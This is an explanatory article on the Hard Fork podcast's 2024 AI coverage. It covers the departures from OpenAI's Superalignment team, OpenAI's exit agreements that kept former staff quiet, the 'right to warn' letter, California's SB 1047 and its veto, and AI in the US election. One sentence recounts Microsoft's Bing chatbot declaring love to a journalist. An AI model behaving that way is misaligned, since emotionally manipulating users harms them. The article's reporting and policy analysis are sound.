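# The Hard Fork podcast in 2024: OpenAI departures, SB 1047 and reasoning models

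## What was Hard Fork, and what did it cover in 2024?

Hard Fork is a weekly technology podcast from The New York Times. Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the paper, and Casey Newton, who writes the independent newsletter Platformer, hosted it from October 2022 to September 2026. They had planned a show about cryptocurrency, but ChatGPT came out a few weeks after their first episode, and artificial intelligence became its main subject.

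By 2024 the hosts were explaining AI to a general audience. That year, safety researchers left OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, and the governor vetoed it. The United States held its first presidential election since ChatGPT's release. OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

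Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Much of the worry about AI safety is that companies will build AGI before they know how to align it.

### From crypto to AI

In *Leaving The Times*, his June 2026 farewell to the paper, Roose recalls pitching a three-host show called "Not Gonna Make It", about crypto, meme stocks and the metaverse. The Times turned it down. Then the journalist Kara Swisher left her Times podcast, which freed a feed that already had subscribers, and the paper gave it to Roose and Newton. Their second-choice name, "Hard Fork", was another crypto term, for a change to a blockchain's rules that splits it from the older version. Early reviewers mostly wanted to know who the hosts were and how to get them out of Swisher's feed.

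Newton (2026) writes in *What was Hard Fork?* that the two hosts began taking language models "extremely seriously" soon after trying ChatGPT, and that they regularly invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked how they planned to build their systems safely. In February 2023, Roose had a long conversation with Microsoft's new Bing search chatbot, which produced declarations of love for him. Newton credits that conversation with bringing AI safety into the mainstream. This is a generous claim about his co-host's story, though he also recalls how many people ridiculed the story.

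Episodes came out on Fridays and usually ran a little over an hour, split into two or three segments: some news, an interview, and often a game. In the best-known game, HatGPT, the hosts pull headlines out of a hat and improvise a take on each, according to the April 2023 show notes in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of Hard Fork*. Another game, the Hot Mess Express, began in August 2024 as a roundup of the week's strangest tech drama. Newton recalls a house rule that listeners should always hear someone laughing before the theme music.

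The jokes helped the show reach people who would never read a paper on alignment. Roose mentions letters from Silicon Valley chief executives, botanists in Scotland, and 11-year-olds who listened with their parents. The show still covered other subjects in 2024, although Roose says the hosts decided to focus "pretty much exclusively on AI". The notes for the 26 April episode list segments on the TikTok ban, Tesla's bad quarter and a NASA space probe, but none on AI. The previous week's episode was entirely about the show's music.

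### The Altman interview

The show's guests gave it some weight in AI safety debates. Roose counts two interviews with Sam Altman of OpenAI, two with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and three with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI work. The hosts also interviewed people who worked on AI risk. In May 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explained how AI could lead to a doomsday scenario. Two months later Amodei, whose own company was building AI, discussed why it is so hard to build safely.

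The hosts conducted one of their interviews with Sam Altman two days before OpenAI's board fired him, according to the notes to The New York Times' *'Hard Fork': An Interview With Sam Altman*.

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, shocking much of the staff and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate partner. Microsoft hired him on Sunday night to lead a new AI venture. By Tuesday night he was back as OpenAI's chief executive, with an overhauled board whose new members included Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers.

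Roose and Newton put out three episodes in five days. The notes to the first, collected in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Hard Fork*, give no reason for Altman's firing and mention many unknowns. The second, on 21 November, included the interview with Altman and an update on the weekend. The Times later reissued the interview to help explain how Altman had become controversial inside his own company. It could only partly do so, because the hosts had recorded it before the crisis and so asked nothing about the dismissal. The interview is still useful as a record of Altman's view of AI's future before the crisis gave him anything to defend.

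### The 2024 episodes

These nineteen episodes are the most directly relevant to AI safety, AI policy and the companies building AI. Each Hard Fork title combines the names of the episode's segments, but only the AI segments and their guests are listed here. Dates and titles for the autumn episodes come from The New York Times' *Hard Fork* episode list, which doesn't include guests or descriptions, so a dash marks those gaps. My Podcast Data has fuller notes for the episodes up to August and the 4 October episode.

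| Date (2024) | AI segments | Guest | AI topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | The Times Sues OpenAI | None listed | The paper's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft |
| 19 January | The AI Election | None listed | OpenAI's plan to fight election disinformation |
| 23 February | Demis Hassabis on the Path From Chatbots to A.G.I. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Existential risk and when AGI might arrive |
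| 8 March | Musk vs. OpenAI | None listed | Elon Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's reply |
| 12 April | A.I.'s Data Wall | None listed | Limits on public training data |
| 17 May | OpenAI's Flirty New Assistant | None listed | GPT-4o and its emotive voice |
| 24 May | ScarJo vs. ChatGPT | None listed | Scarlett Johansson's refusal to voice GPT-4o |
| 31 May | Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check | Josh Batson, Anthropic | Google's AI search answers; research into how models work inside; recent safety news |
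| 7 June | An OpenAI Whistle-Blower Speaks Out | Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | Alleged recklessness at OpenAI |
| 2 August | Google DeepMind's Math Olympiad | Pushmeet Kohli, Google DeepMind | A silver-medal score by AI models |
| 9 August | Is the A.I. Bubble Popping? | None listed | Market swings and the case that AI is overhyped |
| 23 August | What Happened to the A.I. Election? + ChatGPT for Mayor | Sheera Frenkel, The New York Times; a mayoral candidate in Wyoming | Why few campaigns were using AI |
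| 13 September | Yuval Noah Harari's A.I. Fears | – | Harari's concerns about AI |
| 20 September | OpenAI's Reasoning Machine | – | OpenAI's o1 |
| 4 October | Can California Regulate A.I.? | None listed | The SB 1047 veto and 18 AI bills the governor signed |
| 18 October | Powerful A.I. By 2026? | – | How soon powerful AI might arrive |
| 25 October | Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide? | – | AI and a teenager's death |
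| 1 November | We Are Not Ready for A.G.I. | – | Preparing for AGI |
| 13 December | Cult of Claude | – | Anthropic's chatbot, Claude |

OpenAI or its products come up in at least nine of the nineteen episodes, including four weeks running from 17 May to 7 June. Up to the end of August, four of the guests had experience inside an AI company. Hassabis and Kohli still worked for Google and Batson for Anthropic, while Kokotajlo had left his employer. So most of what guests said about safety in those months came from people who worked in the industry or had just left it.

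That is a reasonable way to learn what the companies are doing, but it is less useful for judging whether they should be doing it, and a lot depends on how hard the hosts pushed back.

### What the notes leave out

The show notes are a good guide to the topics the hosts featured and the guests they invited, but they record little of what anybody said. The 31 May notes, for instance, list a segment on recent developments in AI safety but mention only one, OpenAI's withdrawal of Newton's early access to its new voice assistant for safety reasons. They don't record what else the hosts discussed in that segment or which side each of them took. For several autumn episodes, the open record contains only a date and a title.

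Newton's Platformer columns and outside reports fill some of the gaps. But the columns may not match what he said on the podcast, since he can argue a position in Platformer that he softened on air or that Roose talked him out of.

Roose also said in Longform's *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose* that print pieces feel definitive, whereas on a podcast the hosts can admit they don't know what to make of something and tell the listener to "ask me again in a month". A single episode is therefore weak evidence of what either host had concluded.

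### The hosts' interests

Hard Fork's most obvious conflict of interest came from its publisher, The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement at the end of December 2023. Throughout 2024, the company that produced the show was in a legal fight with the company the hosts discussed most. The hosts covered the lawsuit and what it meant for news publishers in the first episode of the year. A listener might still suspect them of being harsh on OpenAI because their publisher was suing it, or of going easy on it to keep its executives coming on the show. A list of topics does not show whether either happened.

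Newton opened his September 2026 column by noting that it mentioned AI and that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. He also linked to a fuller ethics disclosure on Platformer. Mentioning AI is a low threshold for disclosure, but a sensible one, since almost any AI story affects Anthropic's interests somehow. He didn't say in the column when the job or the relationship began, so it's unclear whether he already had this tie when Batson came on the show in May 2024, or when the hosts discussed the "cult" of Claude that December.

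*Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) lists Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*, an account of the race to build artificial superintelligence, for release on 6 October 2026. Books on this subject sell better if readers think the race matters.

The same goes for the show. "The more we talked about AI, the more people listened", Newton writes. I don't read much bad faith into any of this, since plenty of reporters follow a subject because they think it is important and then find that readers agree. But both hosts had something to gain from AI being a big story, whether the news was frightening or wonderful.

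### The end of the original show

Roush (2026), in *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*, reported on 18 June 2026 that Roose would leave the paper in August and start a company with Newton. Roose's own announcement also put the final episode in August, but the show continued into September. The hosts played what they billed as the final HatGPT on 28 August, according to the notes in The New York Times' *Hard Fork* feed. Their farewell episode on 18 September included a segment on why everyone was suddenly talking about AI safety and a long session of listeners' questions.

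The New York Times kept the *Hard Fork* name. The writer Max Read took over as guest host in October, joined by a changing panel of Times reporters, according to the podcast's later notes. New episodes were still appearing in the feed in November 2026.

Roose and Newton's new show, Machine Gods, began in the week of 22 October 2026. It comes out twice a week, and NPR, the American public radio network, distributes it and sells its advertising. Flynn and Fischer report that Roose and Newton own the company behind it equally, and Platformer remains a separate business.

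In *Introducing Machine Gods*, Newton and Roose (2026) call their approach "AI realism". They place themselves between sceptics, who think language models have flaws that will keep them well short of superintelligence, and accelerationists, who want the government to speed up the technology's development. They argue that both camps' views partly reflect self-interest. This is a fair point, and it also applies to Newton and Roose, journalists who have started a company to cover AI.

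The hosts say they took safety warnings from AI company staff seriously at Hard Fork, and they promise to keep doing so because the people giving them "have been right about a lot of things for a long time". They also say they have resisted being "doomer journalists", because coverage with room only for panic leaves people feeling helpless. For the second episode of their new show, they interviewed two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired.

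## How did it cover the departures from OpenAI and the agreements that kept former staff quiet?

Hard Fork covered this story gradually. The two leaders of OpenAI's best-known safety team resigned on Tuesday 14 May 2024, and within ten days reporters had found out why so few former employees criticised the company. The show released four episodes between 17 May and 7 June. Judging by its show notes, the first did not mention the resignations. In the fourth, the hosts interviewed a former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's exit papers.

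### The end of the Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, announced on 14 May that he was leaving. Jan Leike posted "I resigned" soon afterwards. The two had run the Superalignment team, which OpenAI created in July 2023 to work on controlling AI smarter than people. According to *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024), the company aimed to solve the problem within four years and pledged 20% of its existing computing power to it. Three other people had already left in 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information.

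Sutskever, who had helped to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 and then apologised for it, left on warm terms, saying he trusted OpenAI to make AGI "both safe and beneficial". Leike didn't explain his resignation until Friday 17 May, which may be why Newton's column the following week gave that as the date he resigned. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike's posts, in which he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research.

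Leike also complained, more concretely, that his team had been "struggling for compute", meaning the computing power it needed for its research. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a timeline posted that week, records the complaint. Somebody on the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often denied the team's requests for compute. This part of Leike's criticism matters most because outsiders could compare it with a public promise. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied on 18 May with a long statement that, in Newton's judgement, never addressed the criticism directly.

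In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argued that because OpenAI had the best models to study, people who feared AGI would leave only if the company had stopped supporting safety work. If that work had merely become unnecessary, he reasoned, Sutskever and Leike could have moved to well-paid jobs making the models more capable. The argument is good for Leike, who said much the same himself, but weaker for Sutskever, whose public statement suggested the opposite. Salib also gives little weight to rival labs. A researcher who thought Anthropic or Google DeepMind would support the work better had a reason to leave even if OpenAI still cared somewhat about safety.

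### What leavers had to sign

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, published her first story on the exit agreements on 17 May. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, she wrote that the terms barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for life. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

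The following week Vox published a set of the papers that OpenAI (2024) had used that year. They show how the process worked for somebody who resigned:

1. OpenAI sent a letter confirming the resignation. To keep any vested equity, the leaver had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days.
2. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue. This one included that promise, and covered claims over retaliation and whistleblowing. In exchange, the leaver kept the vested equity.
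3. The leaver also agreed not to make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This nondisparagement clause had no end date.
4. The leaver promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever". Lawyers, tax advisers, accountants and immediate family could know, but if one of them talked, the leaver was liable.
5. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs.
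6. The offer lapsed unless the leaver signed within seven days.

OpenAI was therefore requiring departing employees to promise silence in order to keep equity they already had. A new recruit who read about a "release of claims" in the equity paperwork would have had little reason to expect a lifelong ban on criticism.

The papers still allowed departing employees to give information to government agencies and to keep any labour rights that no contract can waive. Those exceptions would help someone reporting a crime, but not someone who wanted to warn the public that a legal product was dangerous.

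The seven-day limit made it hard to get advice. The blog post *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's finding that in two cases people had a week to either sign or risk losing what could be millions of dollars. Most signed. One former employee refused and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped its threat to cancel his equity but told him it could stop him from selling it. Because OpenAI was a private company, he couldn't sell his stake on the stock market.

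### OpenAI backs down

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after Vox's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", and said the company had been fixing the paperwork for about a month.

The complaint was that OpenAI had threatened to take people's equity. His apology dealt with whether it had done so, but a company doesn't have to carry out a threat if nearly everyone gives in to it.

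Vox's second report, on Wednesday 22 May, made Altman's claim of ignorance harder to accept. On 10 April 2023 he had signed incorporation documents for the company that held the staff equity, and according to Business Insider, Piper found several passages granting sweeping powers over that equity. Gizmodo took the leak as a sign that Altman did know, which goes a little far. Chief executives sign long legal documents they haven't read closely, and the signature doesn't show that he knew what the exit letters contained.

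The evidence against Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, is stronger. His signature was on the exit letter itself, under the sentence about the 60 days. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month before, and that the delay was "on me", according to a passage of Vox's report copied out by the blogger Hasnain.

On Thursday 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company was also releasing most of them from their nondisparagement agreements and dropping the language from future exit papers. It did not release those with a "mutual" agreement, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Kwon apologised for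 the distress.

OpenAI made a real concession in less than a week. But former staff still had to protect the company's confidential information, and Bloomberg reported no promise about the right to sell equity.

### Scarlett Johansson and the "Safety Vibe Check"

*OpenAI's Flirty New Assistant + Google Guts the Web*, the New York Times' notes for Hard Fork's 17 May episode, describes segments on GPT-4o and Google's developer conference, as well as a round of HatGPT. All four items on the reading list concern OpenAI's new model or Google. The description doesn't mention the resignations, though the hosts may have done so in passing. Leike's explanation and Vox's first report came out that same day, which may explain the omission.

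Hard Fork returned to OpenAI a week later, on 24 May. The episode notes include the phrase "more drama at OpenAI" and begin with Scarlett Johansson, who voices an AI assistant in the film *Her*. The reading list includes Vox's report on the leaked documents, published two days earlier. The other segments were about a man with a brain implant and Microsoft's new PCs.

Newton had already connected the two stories in *OpenAI loses its voice*, published in his newsletter, Platformer. By his account, Altman asked Johansson to voice ChatGPT and she declined. OpenAI then released a voice called Sky that many people thought sounded like her. Two days before the company demonstrated an updated version in May 2024, Altman asked her agent to reconsider. After the demonstration, he posted the film's title on X. Johansson hired lawyers, and OpenAI withdrew the voice.

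Newton concluded that OpenAI had gone ahead with the closest imitation of Johansson's voice it could get. But OpenAI had hired another actress to create Sky months before Altman first contacted Johansson, according to records obtained by the Washington Post and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Didn't Copy Scarlett Johansson's Voice for ChatGPT, Records Show*. The accusation that OpenAI cloned her voice after she refused therefore looks wrong, though the records don't show why Altman went back to her two days before the demonstration or why he posted the film's title.

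Newton wrote that Johansson's experience possibly wasn't "the most important thing that happened at OpenAI in the past week", and then turned to Sutskever, the exit agreements and the end of the Superalignment team. He argued that safety work had lost its standing inside OpenAI because people wrongly blamed it for Altman's firing. The Johansson story was an easier way into the subject for a general audience than a clause about vested equity, but it held up less well.

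By 31 May, safety had its own segment, "Safety Vibe Check", after Newton lost early access to the voice assistant. The reading list for The New York Times' *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability* also includes an article in which former OpenAI board members argued that AI companies must not govern themselves. The withdrawn access counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, since the company did hold back a product, at least from Newton.

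### Daniel Kokotajlo's warning

Hard Fork released its interview with Kokotajlo on 7 June, in the second half of an episode that also featured Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau. *A Conversation With Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada* (2024) bills it as one of Kokotajlo's first public interviews. He had worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024. In May he told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI".

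The notes for The New York Times' *A Conversation With Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada* say the former OpenAI employee risked almost $2 million in equity to warn of a "reckless culture". "Risked" is accurate, although later accounts often say he gave the money up. He could have lost the equity when he refused to sign the agreement to stay quiet, and OpenAI promised only afterwards that nobody would lose any. The later promise doesn't change the risk he faced when he decided, so his refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show whether he was right about the company.

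Three days before the episode, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, and two came from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

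Its argument starts from who knows what. AI companies hold information about the risks of their systems that the public lacks, and they have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments can supervise them properly, employees are among the few people able to hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the dangers that worried the signatories broke no law. (SB 1047, then before California's legislature, had whistleblower protections of its own.)

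The signatories asked AI companies to give up agreements that ban criticism over risks, and to stop using vested equity to punish such criticism. They wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They also wanted companies to let staff raise concerns in public, as long as the staff protected trade secrets. Their last and most far-reaching request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

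OpenAI had already conceded much of the first request. The last request is harder for any company to accept, because somebody has to decide when the other channels have failed, and under the letter that seems to be the employee. The signatories accepted that staff should go through an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until then.

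### Newton's objection

Before the interview, Roose had broken the story in The New York Times, where Kokotajlo told him that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing to be the first there". Newton, who wasn't very impressed, had responded the same day with a column in his newsletter, Platformer, titled *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

Newton found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in Roose's article. Some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Newton complained that people who sign such letters rarely connect their fears to particular products or decisions, or explain what safe development would look like. He wrote that the argument had begun to feel "a bit tedious" in a year when the harms from language models had been more funny than terrifying. He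 preferred a 165-page paper that Aschenbrenner had published that day, which described a path from GPT-4 to superintelligence and the difficulty of aligning it.

But he suggested that the charges may have had so little supporting detail because the signatories' agreements kept them from saying more. By then OpenAI had released most former staff from the ban on criticism, so this explanation depends mainly on their duty of confidentiality. That duty could still prevent a former employee who was free to call OpenAI reckless from describing the internal test or meeting that would persuade anybody.

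Newton also judged the letter rather narrowly. Less than three weeks earlier, Leike, who ran the team, had made a specific complaint about computing power. That complaint and the leaked exit papers were stronger evidence against OpenAI than anything in the letter.

He still backed the signatories' main request. He concluded that people inside AI companies who saw dangers coming should be able to discuss them openly, and that the companies should put alignment research first. This was consistent with his reservations, because nobody can tell how strong the insiders' evidence is while contracts keep them from showing it.

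OpenAI told the Times that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It had also set up a hotline where employees could raise concerns anonymously. The company-run hotline partly met the signatories' request, but they had also asked for a way for current and former employees to take concerns to regulators and independent experts.

The episode's reading list linked to pieces by both Roose and Newton, who interviewed Kokotajlo. Roose's article reported the charge of recklessness, and Newton's column raised a serious objection to it.

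### More departures, and Kokotajlo's forecasts

People kept leaving OpenAI over the summer. In August Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had greatly reduced the number of AGI safety researchers there. Eight more had left, including co-founder John Schulman, who in May had looked likely to take over Superalignment's work.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced on 25 September that she was leaving, as did Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, and other research leaders. *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI* (Hetzner, 2024) notes that Altman was planning to remove the company from its nonprofit's control. Axios (2024) reported that Murati wanted time for her "own exploration" and that OpenAI was close to completing a huge funding round.

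The evidence that she left over safety is mixed. Transformer, a newsletter on AI, reported that she told Altman she was leaving only hours before she told the public, which doesn't suggest a friendly parting. It also cited press reports of burnout, feuding executives and unrest over safety testing, but said nobody outside the company really knew why she and the others had left.

Kokotajlo told TIME in 2024 that "a sane civilization" wouldn't build such powerful technology before it knew how to keep it safe. He then turned to forecasting, founding the AI Futures Project and becoming lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. A follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is about how the world might still get through the arrival of superintelligence. In July 2026 he appeared on The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026). The programme's description gave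 his estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction as 70%, while the episode's title uses the same figure for AI going "horribly wrong", which is less specific than extinction.

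## How did it cover SB 1047 and AI in the US election?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Newton called it premature in August, and Hard Fork opened its 4 October episode by discussing Governor Gavin Newsom's veto. The show began its election coverage early in the year with OpenAI's plan to fight disinformation, and by late August the hosts were asking why so few campaigns used AI.

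### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied to very few models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), gave a developer duties only if training a model took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that computing cost over $100 million. It also covered a company that trained such a model further, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would set the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

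The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime, such as one involving intent or gross negligence. The definition included other harms of similar severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

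The developer's main duties followed the life of the model:

- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for critical harm. The public would get a redacted copy.
- Before release, it had to run the tests, keep enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
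- Every year from 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor. A senior executive also had to sign an annual statement of compliance.
- If something went wrong, such as the theft of a model, it had 72 hours to tell California's Attorney General.

SB 1047 let companies train and release models without an official's approval, and the state would enforce the law afterwards through the courts. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that is $10 million. The maximum was 30% for later violations, and the state could also seek damages. A developer's main defence was that it had taken "reasonable care", which a court would judge partly by comparing its safety protocol with those of its competitors.

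The bill's whistleblower rules matched part of what Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the "right to warn" letter had asked for in June. They barred developers from using employment terms to stop staff from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. They also required developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The bill gave staff no new right to go to the press.

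California's Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). The final version passed the Assembly 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate 30–9 the next day, according to the reference article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. OpenAI released o1 while the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision, and he vetoed the bill on 29 September.

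### The case against the bill

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic offered cautious support after winning changes. Some of the most useful criticism came from Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter of 7 August, she argued that the bill would stop companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the original developer would be liable for what strangers did with its model, and that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

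Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), sent four days later, said the shutdown rule covered only models still in the developer's possession. The final text supports him, since it defines a full shutdown as covering models "controlled by a developer". Lofgren's point about liability is stronger. The developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies of its model didn't pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do once thousands of strangers have the model on their own machines. Whether that is a flaw depends on how dangerous the model is, because the bill was meant to make companies hesitate before giving away a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon.

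Wiener replied that the $100 million threshold left out nearly all start-ups. That addresses the direct cost to them, but Lofgren had argued that small companies depend on models that big companies give away. They could lose out even if the bill didn't cover them.

Some of the other attacks were wrong. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents had misdescribed what perjury meant in the bill, how broadly the "kill switch" applied and which developers the bill covered. Companies had been warning that start-up founders could go to jail. By the final version, legislators had removed the requirement to certify safety testing under penalty of perjury.

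Lofgren also thought the science was too young, because nobody yet had standard tests for whether a model could cause critical harm. She wanted legislators to address harms they could already see first, such as discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes. Wiener pointed to a draft federal guide on managing misuse, and to experts who feared that models would soon help people make new pathogens. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for settled standards. A duty of reasonable care can work before the science settles, because a court can ask what a careful company would have done at the time, but the duty would have left developers unsure how much testing was enough.

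### Newton's "premature"

In his mid-August Platformer column, *Kill AI Bill*, Newton framed the dispute as a question of whether the law should go after the person who uses an AI to cause harm or the company that made it. Congress had largely shielded internet companies from liability for what their users posted, but SB 1047 took the opposite approach.

He sided, fairly gently, with the members of Congress who opposed the bill, calling it "if nothing else — premature". He wrote that today's models "have shown no risk of creating catastrophic harm". He preferred one national law to fifty state experiments, and he thought President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave some protection in the meantime.

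The weak point is the word "today's", because the bill was aimed mostly at models that companies had yet to build, and its audits would not have started until 2026. A legislature that waits for a dangerous model before drafting a law will be late. The executive order also proved a poor backstop, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Newton's preference for a national law was reasonable, but Wiener had already objected that Congress had passed almost no major technology legislation in decades.

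Newton's account of the August amendments also does not match the final bill. He wrote that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Under the bill as passed, the Attorney General could sue over any violation and ask a court to stop it, without waiting for a disaster. Only the largest penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat. Newton wrote about two weeks before the final votes, so he may have been working from a summary of the changes.

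Newton correctly suspected that narrower bills on deepfakes and election ads had a better chance than SB 1047 of getting Newsom's signature.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to regulating models by their size. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a huge one, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its AI in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. But he thought there was a problem to solve, and agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

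His point about size has some merit. Regulators could have changed the computing threshold every year, but they had no power to lower the $100 million floor, so a dangerous model might have fallen below it as training got cheaper. Supporters replied that it made sense to start with the largest models because they had the greatest potential for harm. The risk of missing some dangerous models is a reason to widen the law rather than reject it.

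The point about settings is weaker. Newsom complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, but its duties fell mainly on the company that trained the model and concerned only critical harm. A shop that used the model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under it. A chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen may also be running on an ordinary laptop, which no list of high-risk settings would include.

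In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office accused the governor of saying that the bill both went too far and didn't go far enough. Wiener said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to change the text. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized most of the requirements as having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. That summary understates the audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

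Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose new rules. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist, would lead the group. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and her AI start-up had raised $230 million.

### The 4 October episode

The notes for Hard Fork's *Can California Regulate A.I.?* describe SB 1047 as "an A.I. safety bill that would have curtailed the growth of the technology", which is how its opponents saw it. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Meta told legislators the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". Even Newsom was more careful, writing of the "potential expense" of curtailing innovation.

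The text contains no limit on how large a model could be, how many a company could build or how fast. It would have added costs, and a company whose model failed its tests might have had to fix it or hold it back. It might also have discouraged open releases, as Lofgren feared. Supporters expected little effect on growth. Wiener noted that companies had threatened to leave California over its data privacy law too, and that the state was still the centre of the industry. The notes turned a disputed forecast into a fact, in the only description of the bill they gave. (The hosts may well have been more careful on air.)

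The notes add that 18 other AI bills Newsom had signed received "a lot less attention", and promise a walk through them. TidBITS's *California Moves to Regulate AI by Signing 18 New Bills Into Law* gives a sense of their range, from deepfake nudes to studios making AI clones of dead performers. Covering them was a good choice for a general audience, because listeners were far more likely to encounter a deepfake than a model that had cost $100 million to train. But these laws mostly dealt with particular uses of AI and were no substitute for SB 1047. Wiener said the veto left companies building extremely powerful AI with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

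### The AI election that wasn't

Some of those 18 laws were about elections, and they came late in a campaign that AI had not dominated. In Hard Fork's *What Happened to the A.I. Election?* (2024), released on 23 August, the Times reporter Sheera Frenkel described AI products that campaigns had turned down, including endorsements from long-dead historical figures and a synthetic Donald Trump. The episode's reading list linked to an article called "The Year of the A.I. Election That Wasn't".

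The hosts also interviewed Victor Miller, who had run for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, a city of just under 65,000 people, on a promise to let a chatbot make the decisions. Thier (2024) reports in *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* that Miller built the bot himself, named it VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) and offered to serve as its "meat avatar". OpenAI, whose technology he was using, rushed to shut it down.

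Frenkel's examples are good evidence that campaigns weren't buying. They are weaker evidence about whether AI swayed voters, because a foreign government or a teenager could make a fake without a campaign's involvement, and the country hadn't voted yet.

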